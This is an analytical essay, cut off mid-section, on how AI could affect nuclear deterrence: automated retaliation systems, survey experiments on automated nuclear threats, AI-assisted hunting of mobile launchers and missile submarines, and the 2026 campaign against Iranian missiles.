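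They considered four options. The United States could build forces able to survive a surprise attack, such as missiles moved by road and rail, though this means accepting huge losses before retaliating. It could improve its intelligence and strike first when an attack seemed imminent. It could place missiles near its opponents' borders, so that they had equally little time to react and might prefer to negotiate. Or it could build a command system based on AI. Striking first and moving missiles closer would both give an opponent more reason to fear a disarming strike, so automated retaliation looks restrained by comparison.

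Under the 2024 article's proposal, a president would go through possible attacks with advisers soon after taking office and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the AI system would process warning data faster and suggest the option closest to the president's earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the incoming attack to one of those choices and authorise the response itself. Several algorithms of different design would have to produce the same assessment, and a human would be brought in if they did not. Lowther and McGiffin argue that this would leave the decision with the president, who would have made it calmly and in advance. That is true of the choice of response, but the software would still determine whether an attack was under way, and which one.

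The proposed American system would have a looser trigger than Perimeter. On most accounts, Perimeter acts only after nuclear explosions on home soil, while the American system would act on weapons still in flight, making it an automated form of launch on warning. The president's chosen responses could also include strikes on silos, as US targeting policy requires, so the system would not separate retaliatory from counterforce roles by target either.

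The best-argued reply came from the weapons analyst O'Brien (2019), who doubted in *Whither Skynet?* that the threat had changed much. The Avangard, a Russian warhead that glides and manoeuvres to its target, is slower over a long route than an ordinary ICBM, so it gives leaders more time. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are dangerous, but they already were in the Cold War. Some American missile submarines are always at sea and would survive an attack on Washington.

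O'Brien also doubted that a computer could interpret a nuclear crisis. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a program that mastered the board game Go, but a Go player can always see where the stones are. In a crisis, an adversary feeds false data to the other side's sensors, and in a war it destroys some of them. O'Brien preferred to protect the people who give the orders, with mobile command posts, back-up communications, and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air. Submarine captains could also carry a sealed "letter of last resort" telling them what to do if their government no longer exists.

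Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, replied that critics had attacked a caricature. Lowther argued that AI was only one of four options, that it would improve, and that nobody expects perfection of human officers, who suffer from stress and groupthink. Lowther was right that AI would improve, and Schwartz and Horowitz, writing in August 2026, think recent advances make automated launch technically believable. But better software does not replace a destroyed sensor, and O'Brien's alternatives deal with the loss of a president without relying on software to recognise an attack. Lowther also worries that both the peacetime network and its hardened wartime back-up might fail before an order gets through. This is a real weakness, but it is a reason to build a tougher network, and an automatic launch order would have to travel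 over the same links.

### Knowing that an attack has happened

A system built only to retaliate depends on a correct judgement that an attack has taken place. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether to pass the warning up a chain of command that might have ordered immediate retaliation. He judged the warning to be a computer error and reported a malfunction, and no missiles arrived.

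If the Soviet Union had connected Oko directly to its missiles, a machine built to retaliate would have launched a nuclear first strike. Perimeter, as Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, would not have launched, because nothing had exploded. Waiting for explosions is therefore much safer than acting on warnings, but the country has to accept being hit first, which Lowther and McGiffin want to avoid.

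Even a very good detector is not enough by itself. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a real attack comes on one day in a million, and that a detector never misses one but gives a false alarm on one day in 100,000. In a million days it will give about ten false alarms and one real one, so an alarm has only a 9 per cent chance of being real. Suppose the system also requires a second condition, such as lost contact with the leadership, that always accompanies a real attack and otherwise occurs on one day in a thousand. If the two kinds of error are independent, they coincide on one day in 100 million, and an alarm that meets both conditions is 99 per cent likely to be real.

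Perimeter's two conditions follow this logic, as does the American practice of confirming a satellite's warning by radar. It depends heavily on the two signals being independent. If one false explosion signal in ten comes with a loss of contact, perhaps because a conventional war is damaging sensors and cables together, the 99 per cent falls to 50. Lowther and McGiffin's agreeing algorithms have the same weakness. They may differ in design, but they would use the same sensors and would probably be trained on similar simulations, because, as Horowitz points out, there are no large records of real nuclear attacks to train on.

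Software's output can also reflect the fears of the people who supply its data. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their 2026 paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) describe VRYAN, a Soviet program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it mostly information that fitted their belief in American aggression. Its output helped cause a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise.

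Leaving the last step to a person helps only if that person is willing to doubt the machine, as Petrov was. Horowitz worries that officers who rely on a warning system will stop looking for its mistakes, a tendency known as automation bias, or that governments will employ fewer watch officers because the software seems so good.

### Poseidon and other uncrewed weapons

A state can try to make retaliation certain by automating the order to launch, or by building an uncrewed weapon that can get past any defence. O'Brien describes Russia's Poseidon as a fast, deep-diving torpedo with a nuclear reactor, a large nuclear warhead and enough range to cross an ocean. It would explode off a coastal city or port. Russia was also developing the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that could take a long, indirect route to its target. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz,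 August 2026) still listed nuclear-armed underwater drones and nuclear-powered cruise missiles among the systems under development in Russia.

O'Brien traces weapons such as Poseidon to a long-standing Russian fear that accurate American conventional missiles, combined with missile defences, could give the United States a first-strike advantage. The fear is reasonable, since even an imperfect defence might stop the few Russian missiles that survived a first strike. Poseidon would avoid that defence by travelling underwater.

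Poseidon is quite well suited to a purely retaliatory role because it can ruin a port but can't reach a silo in Nebraska. It has some counterforce use, since it could destroy submarines at their base, but submarines already at sea would survive.

The main weakness of an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle is the loss of human control after launch. At 100 kilometres an hour, it would take more than three days to travel 8,000 kilometres. In that time a government might agree to a ceasefire or discover that it had launched by mistake, but seawater blocks most radio signals, so the vehicle might never receive an order to stop. A ballistic missile can't turn back either, but its flight lasts only half an hour, which leaves less time for circumstances to change. On a crewed submarine, somebody can question a garbled order. If Russia sent uncrewed vehicles on patrol before a war, it would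 have nuclear weapons at sea with nobody aboard to notice a fault.

An opponent may not see the weapon as retaliatory. Lowther and McGiffin listed Poseidon among the weapons that could defeat the US command system before it had time to respond, and used it to argue for automation. O'Brien replied that Poseidon could not get near Strategic Command's headquarters at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, and was unlikely to get close enough to threaten leaders in Washington. I think O'Brien is right on geography alone, but Poseidon still helped make the case for an American dead hand, even though it makes sense as insurance for Russia.

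### Automated threats and the British public

The automated system described so far responds only to a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz asked what would happen if a government used such a system to protect territory it had seized. No state has openly tried this, so they ran survey experiments in Britain.

The scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has formally ended. Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, which has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. He threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia partly because, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, it has not publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons.

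The study compared two versions of Putin's nuclear threat. In one, humans keep control of the launch. In the other, Putin announces that an AI system will fire automatically if Russia's warning sensors detect the NATO action. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has switched the system on. In a milder baseline version, Putin gives a warning without mentioning nuclear weapons.

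Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, a measure of the threat's credibility, and the chance that Russia would use one by mistake. They also said how much they would support Britain joining the strikes, a measure of the threat's effectiveness. The survey company Prolific supplied the two public samples, and YouGov supplied the sample of members of parliament (MPs). The table compares the automated threat with the human-controlled one.

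| | Public, September 2023 (800 people) | Public, February 2024 (about 1,060) | MPs, October 2024 (117) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Credibility: chance of deliberate nuclear use** | 12.3 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference (39.1 against 38.5 per cent) |
| **Effectiveness: reluctance to join the strikes** | Significantly higher; 20 per cent strongly opposed, against 10.9 | Higher, but not significantly | Significantly higher; support about 9 points lower |
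| **Chance of accidental nuclear use** | Over 13 points higher | Significantly higher | No significant difference (28.2 against 26.3 per cent) |

The second public survey was a harder test because it dropped a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The MPs also read this softer wording. Each member of the public saw only one of the two nuclear threats, while each MP saw both, in random order, to get more information from a small sample.

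The MPs were less willing to fight when a computer controlled the launch, even though they thought a launch no more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate for an unfamiliar system that nobody can bargain with, and so been more cautious. Or they may have thought that an automated threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters because an MP who wants an excuse might find another one if Russia had no such machine.

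The effect on MPs is also fairly small. Nine percentage points in a sample of 117 is about ten people, and the difference on the full seven-point scale was 0.18. Most of the pressure came from Putin's explicit nuclear threat rather than from automation. In Schwartz and Horowitz's earlier version, moving from the vague warning to an explicit nuclear threat under human control shifted the MPs by 0.39 points, and automation added another 0.18.

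*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz's summary for a general audience, initially overstates their findings by saying that automation made the threats both more credible and more effective. The first public survey found both gains, but the second found a clear gain only in credibility, and among MPs the gain was only in effectiveness. The article later acknowledges that MPs found automated threats no more believable, and it calls the effects "meaningful but modest".

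The article and the paper also give different figures for the public's increase in credibility. The article puts it at over 13 points, while the paper gives 12.3 for the first survey and uses "over thirteen" for accidental launches. The article may be using the second survey, since it mentions more than 1,000 citizens, or it may have mixed up the two measures. Neither possibility changes the conclusion much.

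A bigger limitation is that respondents are told as fact that the machine in the scenario exists and is on. Persuading an opponent of this is the hardest part of making such a threat. A real government would have to do it without revealing the software, and the opponent would know that leaders hate giving up control and have good reason to bluff.

### A trigger is a setting

Even modest results weaken the case for separating systems by trigger. A retaliatory system consists of sensors, a rule, and a link to the weapons, and only the rule makes it retaliatory. Perimeter's rule required a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. The rule in the survey required NATO aircraft to come to Estonia's defence. Putin could call both retaliation, since both respond to an attack on Russian forces or territory, but the second protects an invasion of Estonia.

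The owner can change the rule in the middle of a crisis. Lowther and McGiffin present this as an advantage. They describe a president switching the system from manual to automatic and telling the adversary, to discourage an attack. A president could use the same switch to discourage another country from rescuing its ally. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the appeal of handing a threat to a "little black box". The more automatic the response, the less an enemy gains by testing the owner's nerve. This holds whether the owner is defending its homeland or territory it has conquered.

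Hardware can limit a system to retaliation. Seismic, radiation and pressure sensors inside Russia can register a nuclear explosion there, but they can't detect strike aircraft on their way to Estonia. A government that wanted a purely retaliatory system could connect only those kinds of sensors, keep its early-warning radars off the network, and leave the last step to a crew with the power to refuse. To turn this system into the machine in the survey, the government would have to connect new sensors, rewrite and test the software, and remove the crew. That would take time, and foreign intelligence might notice. The crew also matters because an automated threat frightens people when a computer, unlike officers in a bunker, doesn't care about the consequences.

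This is a sound way to build such a system, and it would protect the owner against many accidents. It would reassure an opponent much less, because the opponent can't inspect it. It might also make bluffing easier, since a government known to have a working Perimeter would be more believable if it falsely claimed to have lowered the system's threshold for launch.

Even with a lower threshold for retaliation, the system does not help its owner find or destroy an opponent's weapons. In the Estonian scenario, NATO would face nuclear blackmail, but its missile submarines would be no easier to find.

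## How AI could help find and destroy hidden nuclear forces

To disarm an opponent, a state has to find weapons the opponent has worked hard to hide and hit them before they move or fire. This takes six steps for each weapon. AI helps a lot with some steps and very little with others.

### Six steps, and how errors multiply

| Step | What has to happen | Where AI helps | What still gets in the way |
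|---|---|---|---|
| **Detect** | A sensor picks up a possible target | Pulling faint signals out of noise | Cloud, darkness, seawater and gaps between satellite passes |
| **Identify** | Analysts or software tell a launcher from a lorry or a decoy | Comparing huge numbers of images with known examples | Camouflage, and a shortage of examples from wartime |
| **Track** | The attacker keeps up with the target as it moves | Linking sightings from different sensors | Tunnels, bad weather and drones with short endurance |
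| **Pass the location on** | The position reaches a commander and then a weapon | Cutting the time that analysis and planning take | Jamming, damaged links and the need for approval |
| **Strike** | A weapon arrives while the target is still there | Matching weapons to targets | Flight time and the number of weapons available |
| **Confirm** | The attacker learns whether the target survived | Comparing images from before and after | Smoke, wrecked decoys and lack of time |

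The first five steps all have to work, so their probabilities multiply. If each works 95 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys a given launcher about 77 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 5). The chance of destroying all of ten launchers is then about 8 per cent. For an even chance of destroying all of a hundred, each step would have to work 99.86 per cent of the time.

Confirmation allows a second attempt, which would raise the chance of success from 77 per cent to about 95 per cent. That helps greatly in an ordinary air campaign, but in a disarming strike, a launcher that survives the first attempt may fire before the second.

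These figures assume that launchers escape detection or destruction independently of one another, which may not be true. If the software can't detect launchers under one kind of netting, it will miss every launcher hidden that way. In the extreme case, where the same faults affect all hundred launchers, the attacker has a 77 per cent chance of destroying all of them and a 23 per cent chance of destroying none. A planner might find those odds more tempting than the odds with independent failures, or much more frightening.

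False alarms are a further problem for identification. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and 100,000 lorries of about the same size, and the software recognises 95 per cent of the launchers but mistakes 1 per cent of the lorries for launchers. It will flag 95 launchers and 1,000 lorries. The attacker then has to check them with other sensors, which takes time, or attack all 1,095 vehicles.

### The argument that hiding is getting harder

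Much of the current debate goes back to Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. In their 2006 model, a US first strike destroyed Russia's entire arsenal. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017), they argued that technology was weakening the ways all nuclear states protect their weapons. Their summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, covers how accuracy weakens hardening and how sensors weaken concealment. It also covers redundancy, or having large and varied forces, which has declined because of cuts since the Cold War.

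By their figures, a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, adds that planners can now aim three or more missile warheads at one silo. They used to aim at most two, because the explosions could destroy warheads arriving later, but better accuracy has greatly reduced that risk. In the earlier invented example of 100 silos, where each warhead had an 81 per cent chance of success, two warheads per silo gave about a 2.5 per cent chance of destroying all 100. Three per silo would give about a 50 per cent chance.

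Accuracy also allows smaller warheads. The distance at which an explosion destroys a target grows with the cube root of its yield, so a missile that lands twice as close needs only an eighth of the yield. Press calculates that US missiles could now destroy the same targets as in 1985 with about 1/64 of the yield. His figures for the typical miss, 183 metres then and about 60 now, imply about 1/28. With either reduction, a strike on silos could kill far fewer civilians, which might make it easier for leaders to contemplate.

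The summary suggests that concealment is getting harder but gives no comparable odds. It contrasts the failed search for Iraqi missiles in 1991 with today's radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. Press stresses that a drone circling outside a country's airspace supplies a continuous stream of data, while a satellite supplies a snapshot. He also expects AI to get better at picking launchers and submarines out of background noise as it trains on more recordings of them.

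Commercial imaging satellites have become lighter, cheaper and sharper since the 1980s. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, compare the French SPOT satellites of that decade with the SkySats of the American company Planet. A SPOT satellite weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million and could resolve details 10 metres across, while a SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and can resolve details half a metre across. Planet's 21 SkySats can photograph a given place about six times a day, and the company plans to reach 30.

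Even 30 satellite passes a day leave an average gap of 48 minutes, in which a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 32 kilometres. Cloud also blocks ordinary cameras. Radar works through cloud, and enough radar satellites would shorten the gap, which is why much of the argument about mobile launchers concerns radar.

Recent wars have revived the argument. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, points to Israel's campaign against Iranian missiles in Operation Rising Lion and Ukraine's attacks on Russian strategic bombers. It concludes that China's forces are more vulnerable than its warhead count suggests. The bomber attacks are weak evidence that hidden forces can be found, because the bombers were parked at airfields. Iran's mobile launchers are a much better test, although Israel was attacking a non-nuclear state with poor air defences.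 The larger campaign of 2026 provides more evidence.

### Three routes to defeating a second strike

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, described three ways a state could prevent nuclear retaliation. It could destroy all of a rival's weapons in what strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the rival's command system so that surviving weapons never receive a launch order. Or it could build a missile defence good enough to stop whatever the rival still fires.

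On the second route, Winter-Levy thinks AI matters most for hacking. Nobody outside a government can say how vulnerable its nuclear networks are. But an attacker can't rehearse on the real network without risking discovery, and a rehearsal on a copy is only as good as the attacker's knowledge of a very secret system. Some command bunkers are also about 700 metres underground, so destroying them is harder than finding them. Even if the attack works, a British submarine captain still has a letter of last resort, and Russia may still have Perimeter. Winter-Levy suggests that an attacker could realistically expect only to delay retaliation, which would give it more time to hunt launchers and submarines.

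The third route makes the first easier, since an attacker with a good defence can succeed even if it misses a few missiles. Decoys and cost have always limited such defences, but CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* argues that recent interceptions in combat are a reason to re-examine old assumptions about decoys.

The second and third routes therefore mostly support the first. A state that can't find most of its rival's hidden weapons gains little from delaying their launch orders by an hour, and it would face far more missiles than any existing defence could stop.

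### Mobile launchers

AI is well suited to at least the early steps of the chain for targeting mobile launchers. Winter-Levy points out that the United States probably already collects more data on them than its analysts can read. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software, along with information about the launchers' weight and speed. AI could use this data to narrow the search.

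Mobile launchers are not always hidden. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale's assessment of whether an AI lead could make a disarming strike possible, reports that Russia and China keep their launchers in garrisons in peacetime and send them out when they fear an attack. Tracking therefore matters most in a crisis, when the crews are alert and trying to avoid being tracked.

The main practical objection, made by Horowitz, is that locating a launcher at one moment is not enough to destroy it. The attacker must simultaneously track launchers across a large country, send their positions to the strike forces, and wait for the weapons to arrive, by which time the launchers will have moved. Horowitz thinks that assuming tracking and striking both happen in real time puts a lot of faith in uncertain technology.

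The longer the delay between locating a mobile launcher and striking it, the larger the area it could be in. After an hour, a launcher that moves at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 5,000 square kilometres, though roads and terrain make the real area smaller. Suppose that analysis and planning take half of that hour and the missile's flight takes the other half. If AI cut the time for analysis and planning to zero, the circle would shrink to about 1,250 square kilometres, a quarter of its original size. Faster analysis and planning could not shrink it further, because the remaining half hour is the missile's flight time.

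One of three possible replies to Horowitz is that the attacker doesn't need to know a launcher's exact position. Winter-Levy says that in most unclassified models the attacker uses nuclear warheads to cover the whole area where a launcher could be, so a smaller area means fewer warheads for each launcher. This answers the objection, but it makes the attack much larger and bloodier, and it quickly becomes impractical if the defender adds launchers or decoys.

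Another is to send the missile a new position while it is in flight. Press explains that US nuclear missiles generally don't depend on outside signals, because an enemy could jam or falsify them and a receiver would give hackers a way in. One expert told Press that he wished enemy missiles accepted such updates, because "we'd be in there in a minute". Conventional weapons face fewer restrictions of this kind.

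The last is to use armed drones that can both watch a launcher and strike it, which removes most of the delay. This is plausible against a country that has lost control of its airspace. Over Russia or China, the drones would first have to survive air defences, and an attack on those defences would warn the launcher crews.

Defenders can also make tracking harder with simple measures. Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, studied whether a proposed US radar satellite system could follow China's DF-31 missiles. Li doubted that it could do so continuously if China took fairly simple countermeasures, but also thought the size of the US arsenal left the missiles' survival in doubt. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, is more confident that mobile missiles can survive. He argues that other researchers vastly underestimate the difficulty of tracking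 them because they implicitly assume that the defender operates its launchers badly. In his analysis, simple changes in how crews operate are enough to protect the missiles today, and technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future.

Lalwani's examples of countermeasures are decoy vehicles, netting over roads, and movement at night or under cloud. None requires advanced AI, but a defender has to practise them, and they have drawbacks. Winter-Levy notes that driving launchers faster raises the risk of accidents, and so does giving launch authority to lower ranks in case an enemy interferes with the command system. MacDonald shows that a competent defender can keep its launchers safe, but a government that has never sent its whole force out in a crisis can't be sure it would be that competent.

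### Geist on deception

The RAND analyst Edward Geist, who called AI a potential "fog of war machine", argues that AI will improve decoys. In Lalwani's summary, states could use AI to plan deception well enough to offset the other side's gains in surveillance. A defender could train recognition software on its own launchers, see which features reveal them, and hide those features or copy them onto decoys. It could also give the attacker misleading examples in peacetime by driving its launchers in patterns it would abandon in war.

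Geist also makes the stronger claim that some of the problems involved may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI. Winter-Levy is unsure about that, but both have reason to doubt that a disarming strike would work even if the claim is wrong. The defender needs only a few deceptions to work, so the attacker must see through nearly all of them, and it can't find out in advance which ones have worked. Lalwani imagines officials telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would still have to decide whether to believe that.

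Press replies that the algorithms that were easy to fool were early ones. Machine learning is good at finding subtle patterns in noise, and it should improve with more data and faster processors. The variety of modern sensors supports this reply. A plywood launcher may look right in a photograph, but it also has to reflect radar, shake the ground and emit radio signals like a real one. That makes a good decoy expensive, though probably still much cheaper than a real launcher with a missile on it.

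The defender also faces uncertainty, because it can test its decoys only against its own software and doesn't know what the attacker's software can detect. Press observes that even sceptics accept that the operators of nuclear forces will feel less confident that those forces would survive. Geist may therefore be right that deception keeps a disarming strike out of reach, but the defender may still worry more than before.

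### Missile submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most other radio waves, so navies find submarines mainly by sound. Passive sonar picks up a submarine's own noise, while active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. AI can help with both, and it can compare sonar data with other clues, such as small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field.

*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examines the technologies most often expected to expose submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It finds that only AI applied to passive sonar can improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to appear in the coming decades.

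Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* why better software can improve submarine detection only to a limited extent. An operator who sets a sonar to catch fainter sounds also gets more false alarms, and no program can recover a signal that the ocean has distorted or drowned out. The range at which passive sonar detects submarines appears to be shrinking despite better processing, because submarines have become quieter, some so quiet that they occasionally collide.

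Underwater drones could bring sensors closer, but Horowitz doubts that they could track missile submarines in real time. The drones are small, so they have little power, and they have to stay quiet while sending reports through water that carries signals poorly. The number of drones needed would also be very large. If each could detect a submarine 5 kilometres away, a figure chosen only for illustration, it would cover about 80 square kilometres. Covering 30 million square kilometres of open ocean would then take nearly 400,000 drones.

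The same calculation gives about 20,000 for the Sea of Okhotsk, where some Russian missile submarines probably operate. This is one reason not to treat all submarines alike. US submarines sail straight into the open ocean and rely on its size to stay hidden. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect and have to pass US allies to reach open water, so they usually stay near home in protected areas called bastions.

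During parts of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, according to the Belfer Center summary. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was very good at this between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. But he says it was never good enough for a splendid first strike. The United States had 96 attack submarines in 1985, by Stefanick's count, and only 50 in 2022.

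Ryan Snyder, Benoît Pelopidas and colleagues replied in *New Era or New Error?* (2019) that Lieber and Press, in extending their argument to submarines, had given no valid technical basis for thinking US submarines are vulnerable. The Soviet example doesn't provide one, because Soviet submarines were louder and operated in narrower seas.

An article from City St George's, University of London, suggests that the oceans could become far more transparent by the 2030s as AI helps navies predict where submarines will go. Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a Chinese network that runs from the seabed to space and covers parts of the western Pacific. Such a network could make those waters dangerous for US attack submarines, but it would do much less to expose US missile submarines, which can patrol elsewhere.

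It would also protect China's own missile submarines, which supports Stefanick's main argument that new technology should help a country defend its submarines sooner than it helps a rival find them. Sensors are easier to install, repair and guard near home than in distant waters. Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for 20 years and beyond.

### Could a large AI lead change the answer?

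Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks forecasts like these could fail because AI could make the necessary equipment much cheaper. In Pimpale's view, a disarming strike has always been physically possible, but the satellites, interceptors and underwater drones for it have cost too much. A country with much better AI than its rival could automate most of the engineering and build them at perhaps a tenth of the price, while the rival's costs stayed the same. Pimpale thinks the United States or China could do this by the mid-2030s, and that it would take two to five years once the lead was large enough.

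The argument depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor that can stop it costs $10 million, so defence loses. Defence would win if AI cut the interceptor's cost a hundredfold, to $100,000. The tenfold cut that Pimpale forecasts would only make the two sides even, at $1 million each.

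A tenfold cut in costs is itself hard to reach. Pimpale looks at two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, and finds that research, development and administration make up between about half and two thirds of their spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the spending goes to materials, parts, and skilled work such as welding and assembly. Pimpale replies that the price of parts also includes a lot of engineering time, citing a satellite's star tracker, which can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost a few thousand. This is a fair point, but a tenfold cut would then require the savings to spread through the whole supply chain.

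The forecast also assumes that AI keeps improving at about the pace of recent years. But Pimpale accepts that weapons development would eventually have to wait for people to run physical experiments, however capable the AI became.

The forecasts differ partly because they are about different things:

| Source | Forecast | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Pimpale** | A disarming strike could become feasible by the mid-2030s | One country has a large AI lead and can build cheaply at scale |
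| **Press** | Hiding will keep getting harder | Sensors and software continue to improve |
| **Winter-Levy and Lalwani** | Second strikes will probably survive, with possible windows of vulnerability | Rivals usually have time to adapt |
| **MacDonald** | Mobile launchers can survive into the near future | Defenders operate them well |
| **Stefanick** | Missile submarines stay reliable for 20 years and beyond | New sensors help to protect submarines sooner than to threaten them |
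| **Sanchez** | A threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely for decades | The technologies now under discussion are the ones that matter |

Pimpale and Sanchez disagree most sharply about submarines. Pimpale expects large numbers of satellites to find them, using radar to detect the wakes of moving submarines in some conditions and lasers to search below the surface in clear water. Drones would then follow the submarines. Sanchez considered space-based sensors and found no real improvement in detection. If Sanchez is right, cheaper satellites won't help, because a sensor that can't reliably detect submarines isn't useful even if a country buys thousands. Pimpale's argument is stronger for mobile launchers. Radar satellites can detect vehicles on land, and their main weakness is the gap between passes, which a country can shorten by buying more satellites.

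Even then, Pimpale doesn't expect the attacker to find everything. The scheme relies on missile defence, including roughly 100,000 interceptors in orbit, to stop what survives. No country could hide such a project, so its rival would have years to build more missiles, disperse them or put its forces on higher alert. But Pimpale warns that the country with better AI might respond to each countermeasure faster than its rival could produce the next.

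Winter-Levy raises the possibility that the United States could become much better at analysing data it already collects without a rival noticing, since no new satellites would appear. The danger is greatest when such progress outpaces the rival's ability to adapt. But better analysis helps mostly with detection, identification and tracking, and the attacker would still be limited by the flight time of its missiles and the physics of the ocean. Militaries also take longer to test and adopt a tool than engineers take to write it. A sudden advance in AI could therefore expose some launchers before their owner realised, but it is much less likely to expose a whole force that includes submarines at sea.

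### What conventional war also needs

Nearly every step in the chain has an ordinary military use. In *Countering Mobile Missiles*, Kemp treats the search for shorter-range ballistic missiles as a standard problem of regional war and recommends attacking them both before and after launch. An air force that wants to stop conventional missiles from hitting its bases has to detect, identify, track and strike their launchers, then check the results. According to the Belfer Center summary, modern conventional forces depend on surveillance and precision weapons, which are also the foundation of counterforce. Lieber and Press expect the United States to keep improving both whether or not it wants a better disarming strike.

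Stefanick distinguishes between tactical anti-submarine warfare, which protects ships and targets on land from attack submarines, and strategic anti-submarine warfare, which hunts missile submarines. Both use many of the same sensors, aircraft and attack submarines, so a conventional operation near a Chinese bastion could threaten the missile submarines there even if nobody had ordered forces to target them.

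Conventional war and a disarming strike differ most in what they require for tracking and striking. In a conventional war, destroying half the enemy's launchers over several weeks is a success, and crews can go back for the ones they missed. A disarming strike requires the attacker to know where nearly all the long-range launchers and missile submarines are at the same moment, and to hit them within minutes or hours. There is therefore little conventional use for continuously tracking an opponent's entire nuclear force in peacetime, trailing every missile submarine on patrol, or planning strikes that time attacks on silos, launchers and submarines together. Image-recognition software and data links are useful for both purposes, because an army also needs them to find tanks.

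## The hunt for Iranian missile launchers in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. Destroying its ballistic missiles was one of their main aims, and over 38 days they attacked its mobile launchers, the tunnels that sheltered them and the factories that built the missiles. The campaign was a large test of whether modern forces can find and destroy missiles that move and hide, although it was not counterforce in the narrow sense because Iran has no nuclear weapons.

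Conditions favoured the attackers. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* credits the United States with air supremacy, which let it strike with little risk. Iran still shot down the occasional aircraft, including an F-15E on 3 April. In *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*, Lopez (2026) quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets and destroyed about 80 per cent of Iran's air defence systems.

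### What AI did

Very little is public about AI's role in the campaign. HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict*, by Georgetown University professor Frédéric Lemieux, cites a Reuters report that the Pentagon used Claude, Anthropic's large language model, during the strikes. Reuters relied on one unnamed source, and what Claude did is classified.

The more specific claims in the article are Lemieux's inferences. He writes that AI can combine intercepted signals, images and public information into lists of targets, and that this "likely contributed" to the speed of the first day's attack. He also suspects that AI helped guide drones, partly because US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the American side of the war, mentioned "special capabilities" it would not disclose. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) uses that phrase only at the end of a long list of aircraft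 and weapons, and it may not refer to AI.

The speed of the attack is weak evidence too. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, compared with just over 150 for the US-led coalition in the same period of the 1991 Gulf War. But Lemieux himself compares the pace to the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which took place long before large language models existed. Months of planning and a large supply of precision weapons could make that pace possible without much help from AI. Many of the targets were headquarters and other fixed sites, which are much easier to find than launchers.

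At least one serious error came from outdated intelligence. According to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, the Pentagon's preliminary findings were that US officers had used it to work out the coordinates of what they thought was a military base. The site was a girls' school, and the strike killed an estimated 156 people. Nothing public connects AI to this mistake, but faster analysis doesn't help if the location is wrong.

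The campaign therefore tests sensors, software, planners and weapons working together. It can't show how much worse the attackers would have done without AI.

### Launchers, missiles and launch rates

Officials used three measures of success that are easy to confuse. The number of launchers limits how many missiles Iran can fire at once. The number of missiles limits how long Iran can keep firing, and it falls both when Iran fires missiles and when bombs destroy them. The launch rate depends on both numbers and on commanders' decisions.

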